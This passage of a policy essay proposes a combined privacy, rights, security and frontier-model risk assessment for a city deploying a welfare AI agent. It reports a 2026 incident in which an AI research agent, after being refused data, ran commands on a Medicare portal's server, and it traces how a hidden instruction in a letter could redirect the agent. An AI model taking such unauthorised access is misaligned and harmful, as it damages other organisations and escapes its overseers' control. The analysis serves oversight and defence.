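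The FSA blamed the old rules for letting RBS operate with dangerously little capital. The review team estimated that under the stricter definition of capital adopted after the crisis, the bank's main capital ratio would have been about 2% at the end of 2007. A bank like RBS now needs at least 9.5% in normal times or faces restrictions on its dividends.

Crossing a limit must also have a consequence. In 1991 the United States adopted "prompt corrective action", under which supervisors must take set steps when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Masciandaro and Quintyn explain that these rules protect supervisors from pressure to wait, which can come from politicians, the industry or the supervisors' own wish to avoid embarrassment. The rules did not prevent the American crisis, because a trigger works only if the figure it depends on reflects the problem in time.

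#### Stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession in which house prices fall by a third, and calculates whether each bank would survive it. The supervisor doesn't have to say how probable the event is. The Business Standard's *Financial stability needs supervisors with the ability and will to act* credits the wider use of stress tests with helping supervisors see threats beyond historical data and past experience.

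A stress test shows only how a bank would fare in the scenario tested. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the EU's stress test, which did not assume that a euro area government would default. Dexia held large amounts of government debt, and three governments had to rescue it that October.

Supervisors must also act on the answer. In 2005 the FSA told RBS to improve its stress testing and considered capping its fast-growing commercial lending, but decided that lending growth was a matter for the bank's board. In 2006 it was still asking for better stress tests.

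No single measure covers everything supervisors should examine. The European Central Bank said in a 2025 speech that they should also look at governance, risk culture and the ability to keep operating through disruption. But each extra requirement takes time to check, and the FSA's experience with Basel II shows that work on one prudential rule can also take supervisors' time away from others.

### Whether the comparison survives without loss data

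Someone could fairly object that AI developers can't copy methods that depend on banks' decades of records on defaults and market prices.

This is a strong objection to calculating an expected shortfall for the loss of human control, but a weaker objection to the case for several limits, because the banks' data did not protect them from the crisis. Basel II models drew on large databases of past losses, yet the FSA concluded that the rules "failed entirely" to identify that banks had too little capital overall. Banks had plenty of data on ordinary defaults but little on a collapse of the whole system, which was the risk that mattered most. A single figure could mislead people even with that much data, so developers with less have more reason to distrust one.

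The leverage limit and stress tests were useful partly because they don't require anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster. An AI developer can also work without that estimate by writing a scenario, such as the theft of its model by a hostile government, and testing whether its safeguards would stop the attack. The EU Code's scenarios and capability tiers already work similarly.

But a bank stress test produces a sum of money that the supervisor can compare with the bank's capital, whereas a test of an AI model produces a judgement about what an attacker could do, and specialists may disagree about it. Capital also covers losses from unforeseen causes, up to a known amount. A developer has no equivalent reserve against mass death, so its limits have to prevent the harm, and a mistake in setting them would do more harm than a mistake in a bank's capital ratio.

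## Writing a combined assessment and checking it for hidden risk

Like the bank rules, a combined AI assessment can keep a separate limit for each risk, even when all the assessors work from one description of the system. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Reserve hours for catastrophic risk before anyone starts work.
2. Write one description of the system, its data, its users and its permissions.
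3. Make an index that links every legal requirement to the page that answers it.
4. Have people qualified for each risk judge it separately.
5. Meet to settle conflicts between safeguards.
6. Ask for a separate signature on each risk, and let any signatory stop the launch.
7. Reopen the file after a new model version, a new permission or an incident.

Suppose the developer puts the welfare agent on the market in January 2028, and the city wants to start using it in June. The city installs the agent, which calls a model on the developer's servers. The city keeps its DPIA and FRIA in one file, with further parts on security and the model. The developer keeps a separate file because it assesses different things and much of its evidence is secret. The hours and findings in this example are invented.

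### Reserving hours and describing the agent

The city manager reserves 16 hours for the model part only. The assessor uses them to read what the developer has published, work out what the agent could reach if it ignored its instructions, time how long staff take to disconnect it, and decide what news should lead them to disconnect it. This is not enough time to test for dangerous capabilities.

Besides specialists' time, a developer has to reserve the money, computing power and access to information listed in the European Commission's study of risk responsibilities under the Code of Practice. For example, a specialist with 50 hours but no computing power can't run the tests.

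The city can use the project description section of the Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* for the shared description. That section has no separate heading for what an agent can access, so the city adds a list of the agent's permissions.

| Connection | What the agent may do | Limit outside the model | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims database | Read open claims and write scores | Account can't open closed claims | Head of benefits |
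| Tax records | Look up income | One lookup per claim | Privacy lawyer |
| Payment system | Nothing | System rejects the agent's account | Head of finance |
| Document archive | Nothing | No connector | Nobody |
| Internet | Contact the developer's servers | Firewall blocks other addresses | Security officer |

The security officer tests each limit, for example by trying to suspend a dummy payment from the agent's account. A later update could loosen a limit without anyone noticing. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore recommends automated or continuous checks that settings still match the approved ones.

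### Indexing the legal requirements

The index has at least ten rows, one for each of the four elements in Article 35 of the GDPR and the six in Article 27 of the AI Act. An empty row reveals an omission before an authority finds it. Two rows can point to the same page only if that page meets the requirements of both laws.

No law requires the city to assess catastrophic risk, so an index built only from legal requirements would leave it out. The city adds rows for the model's dangerous capabilities, for loss of control, and for harm the agent could do to other organisations' systems.

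A completed row can still contain a poor answer. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls, and reviews how the Irish regulator supervised AI products from 2021 to 2025. The commission leads EU supervision of many of the largest technology companies and tries to influence their products before launch. Most of its AI cases ended in recommendations, according to the summary in its *DPC AI Insights Report*. The commission reports significant improvements in the legal basis for using data, transparency, collecting no more data than necessary, and the protection of children.

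These companies took part voluntarily, so the findings don't show how common such problems are elsewhere. But the companies can afford large legal departments, so a city should expect its own first draft to need work too. For the welfare agent, a reviewer could start with the legal basis for the tax lookups, the explanation given to claimants, the data the agent doesn't need, and the records of claimants' children.

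The risks in all four areas are also easy to see. The regulator's attention gives assessors a reason to improve the privacy pages but not the pages on the model. The regulator is now turning to AI agents, and Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that it expects more cases involving them. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission confirmed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had recently been in contact with several global companies about them.

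### What the city can learn about the model

The city depends on the developer for most facts about the model and can check only some of them.

| Information | How the city gets it | Whether the city can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's accuracy, limits and known risks | Instructions for use, which the developer must supply | Largely, with tests on old claims |
| Error rates by group | Instructions, where appropriate | Yes, with tests on old claims |
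| Model version, and notice of changes | Contract | Partly, from the agent's logs |
| Safety framework and risk summary | Developer's website, if published | Only that they exist and are current |
| Incidents involving the model | Contract, press and published reports | Rarely |
| Model Report and full capability tests | No right to see them | No |

A European city can use the frameworks and risk summaries that developers publish under California's SB 53, since anyone can read them. Some companies also publish incident reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework.

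The city has to take the rest on trust. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its records for misbehaviour by its models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). No city could repeat that search. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), notes that developers know their models best but don't know the full extent of the risks.

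The city should therefore mark such claims "relied on, not checked" and record each one in the same form:

- **Claim:** the model is below the developer's tier for helping novices make biological weapons.
- **Source:** the developer's public summary of 10 January 2028, for model version 7.1.
- **Evidence the city has seen:** none beyond the summary.
- **If the claim is false:** the city stops using the agent, although the danger would remain elsewhere.
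- **Next check:** at the next model version, or in July 2028 at the latest.

The person who signs the model part then confirms only that the city has recorded its reliance properly, not that the claim is true.

### Judging the risks, meeting and signing

A privacy lawyer judges the DPIA part, and an equality specialist judges the FRIA part with help from an experienced caseworker. The security officer judges the security part, and someone from outside the welfare office judges the model part. The four assessors write their first drafts without seeing each other's ratings, so that one confident colleague doesn't influence the rest.

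They then meet for three hours. They agree with the developer to keep ordinary conversations for a week and suspicious ones for a year. They decide to run the bias test on 2,000 old claims and to have the equality specialist hold the ethnicity data.

The assessors also use the list of permissions to trace what the agent could do if a letter contained a hidden instruction. The payment system would reject an order to stop benefits, but the agent could still change the scores of thousands of other claims, a problem none of the four drafts had mentioned. The assessors therefore limit the agent's account so that, while the agent reads documents from one claim, it can write a score only for that claim.

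Each assessor then accepts the risk, accepts it on conditions or stops the launch. The privacy lawyer accepts it. The security officer accepts it if the new limit passes a test, and the model assessor accepts it if staff can disconnect the agent within ten minutes. The equality specialist stops the launch because the agent wrongly flags 9% of single parents with accurate claims but 4% of other claimants. The city waits for the developer to correct the agent, even though three of the four assessors have accepted the risk.

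The power to stop a launch could make assessors too cautious, since they may get the blame for harm but no credit for a useful system. Assessors who object to a launch should state what evidence or change would lead them to withdraw the objection. The city manager can ask an equally qualified outsider for a second opinion, but can't overrule the objection to meet a deadline. The data protection officer advises the privacy lawyer and puts any disagreement in writing, but doesn't sign because the GDPR gives the officer an advisory role.

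### Reopening the file

The city reopens all four parts when the model version changes, because a new version can change the agent's accuracy, fairness and security at once. When the agent gets a new permission, the city reopens the list of permissions and every part that the permission affects. After an incident, it reopens the part that failed to prevent it. If the developer reports an incident with the same model at another customer, the city reopens the model part too.

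The city leaves a new function switched off until the relevant assessors have signed again. The contract must let the city keep the old model while it repeats its tests on a new one, perhaps for four weeks. The city should install an urgent security fix immediately, however, and test the agent within days. It also reviews the whole file every six months, in case nobody reported a change.

### Checks for a reviewer

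The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the file, such as an internal auditor or a colleague from another city.

#### Removing the catastrophic-risk part

The reviewer removes the model part and asks whether the decision or its conditions would change. In the city's file, the ten-minute limit for disconnecting the agent would disappear, so the model part had some effect. The earlier example with multiplied scores fails this check because removing the model part leaves the highest score the same.

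An assessor could pass by adding a trivial condition, so the reviewer should also ask what finding about the model would have stopped the launch. If nobody can name one, the model part had no real effect on the decision. Asking the same question about the FRIA part can show whether rights have stopped influencing the decision.

#### Planting a known hazard

The reviewer puts a serious fault into a test copy of the file and tells only the city manager. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The planted fault could be a payment system that accepts the agent's account, or a sentence in the developer's risk summary revealing that testers examined the model only with its safeguards on. Such tests would show little about what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards.

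The reviewer records who reports each fault and whether the report reaches someone who can stop the launch. If assessors find the payment fault but miss the one in the risk summary, the model part probably needs more time or a better-qualified assessor. The reviewer must reveal both faults before anyone signs, and must never plant one in the live system.

If each assessor has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, one assessor can easily miss it, but five working independently would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Cities that use the same agent should therefore pool their results.

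#### Comparing hours, tests and evidence

The city planned 40 hours for the DPIA part and 16 for the model part. The reviewer compares planned hours with actual ones, because an uneven split isn't a fault in itself. If the privacy lawyer spent 53 hours and the model assessor only three, time reserved for the model part was probably spent on privacy.

The reviewer also counts the tests for each risk, excluding any run on an earlier version of the agent, and then checks the evidence for each part of the assessment. Some parts may unavoidably rest entirely on the developer's word, but the signatories should know which ones.

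#### Looking for copied conclusions

A city can reuse another city's description of the agent, but it has to reach its own conclusions. The reviewer traces five important conclusions to their evidence and checks that the evidence is newer than the last change to the agent. Searching for identical wording is less reliable, since an AI writing tool can rephrase an old conclusion.

### Testing the procedure on the Medicare breach

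On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs.

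The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information. The incident happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

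Services Australia had not bought this agent and had no reason to assess it. If both organisations had worked under rules like the EU's, the four assessments would have covered different questions.

| Assessment | Who would have done it | What it would have asked | Whether it could have prevented the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Services Australia, if the portal needed one | Could an outsider reach personal data? | Unlikely, for a portal that publishes statistics |
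| FRIA | Nobody, since nobody was deploying the agent | Nothing | No |
| Cybersecurity | Services Australia | Can someone without an account give the server instructions? | Probably, if a tester had tried and the agency had fixed the flaw |
| Frontier safety | OpenAI | What can an internal model reach, and what does it do when a website refuses it? | Possibly |

The cybersecurity assessment had the best chance of finding the problem. An OpenAI executive told the parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and the tester wouldn't have needed to know anything about AI. PM&C calls for fewer old systems and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet, and iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes similar official advice. But someone has to act on what a test finds. ANAO, the national audit office, says earlier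 audits found low cyber resilience in Australian government bodies.

OpenAI could have prevented the breach from its side. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A list of permissions for the research environment would have included internet access, and someone would have had to approve that access. But OpenAI already had some network restrictions, and an assessor might have thought them sufficient.

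A frontier safety assessor might also have ignored the danger, because a break-in at a statistics portal is far less serious than a catastrophe. But when an agent meets a refusal and then breaks into another organisation's server, its behaviour is evidence about loss of control, so developers should report small incidents like this one to the people who assess catastrophic risk.

The right question is much easier to write after the breach. In May 2026, a competent security tester would probably have tried sending instructions to the server, because this is a standard check. It is less certain that anyone would have asked what a research agent does when a website refuses it.

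#### Who learned of the breach and when

OpenAI began reviewing its records after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but told Services Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

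The city can't reopen a file over an incident that nobody reports, so it should give the developer a named contact who is available at all hours. The contract should require a first warning within, say, 72 hours, even if the developer doesn't yet know all the facts. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had waited in order to understand more, and that it now thinks sharing partial information is better.

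The city also needs an incident plan for an agent that causes harm when no attacker is involved. In its review, PM&C found that the Australian government's processes worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise this kind of incident. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. According to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations.

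### Evidence for each step and the cost to a small deployer

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Some steps rest on evidence from other fields, and others are reasoned proposals. The hours in the table are planning estimates for the city.

| Step | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hours reserved for the model part | 16 | Economic theory and the FSA's agenda count; no trial with assessors |
| Shared description and permissions | 20 | Comparison of legal texts and the Catalan form; nobody has measured the saving |
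| Index | 6 | Reasoned proposal |
| Separate judgements on privacy, rights and security | 100 | Economic theory and interviews with privacy professionals |
| Joint meeting of four people | 12 | Hospital research on sharing information, and experiments on defences that conflict |
| Separate signatures | 4 | Comparison with bank rules |
| Reviewer's checks | 12 | Reasoned proposals |
| Reopening the file | 30 a year | Deepwater Horizon and the Medicare breach |

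The first assessment takes 170 hours, or about €10,000 at €60 an hour. The city would have to do most of this work anyway. The model part, index, meeting, signatures and reviewer's checks add 50 hours, but writing the description only once might save 15. The procedure would then add about 35 hours, or €2,100, not counting the yearly updates. A city that has to hire outside specialists would pay more.

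A small town may have one person for all its data protection work and nobody who understands frontier models. It can't divide the judgements among four employees, but it can share assessors with other towns. If ten towns use the same agent, two of them could each write the model part independently and compare results. That would take 32 hours in total, or about three per town, and would give all ten a second opinion. Each town would still have to test the agent on its own claims and check its own permissions.

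A town that can't afford even this should at least keep the list of permissions and test the limits it sets out. The tests need only ordinary IT skills, and the limits work whether an attacker misleads the agent or the model misbehaves on its own.
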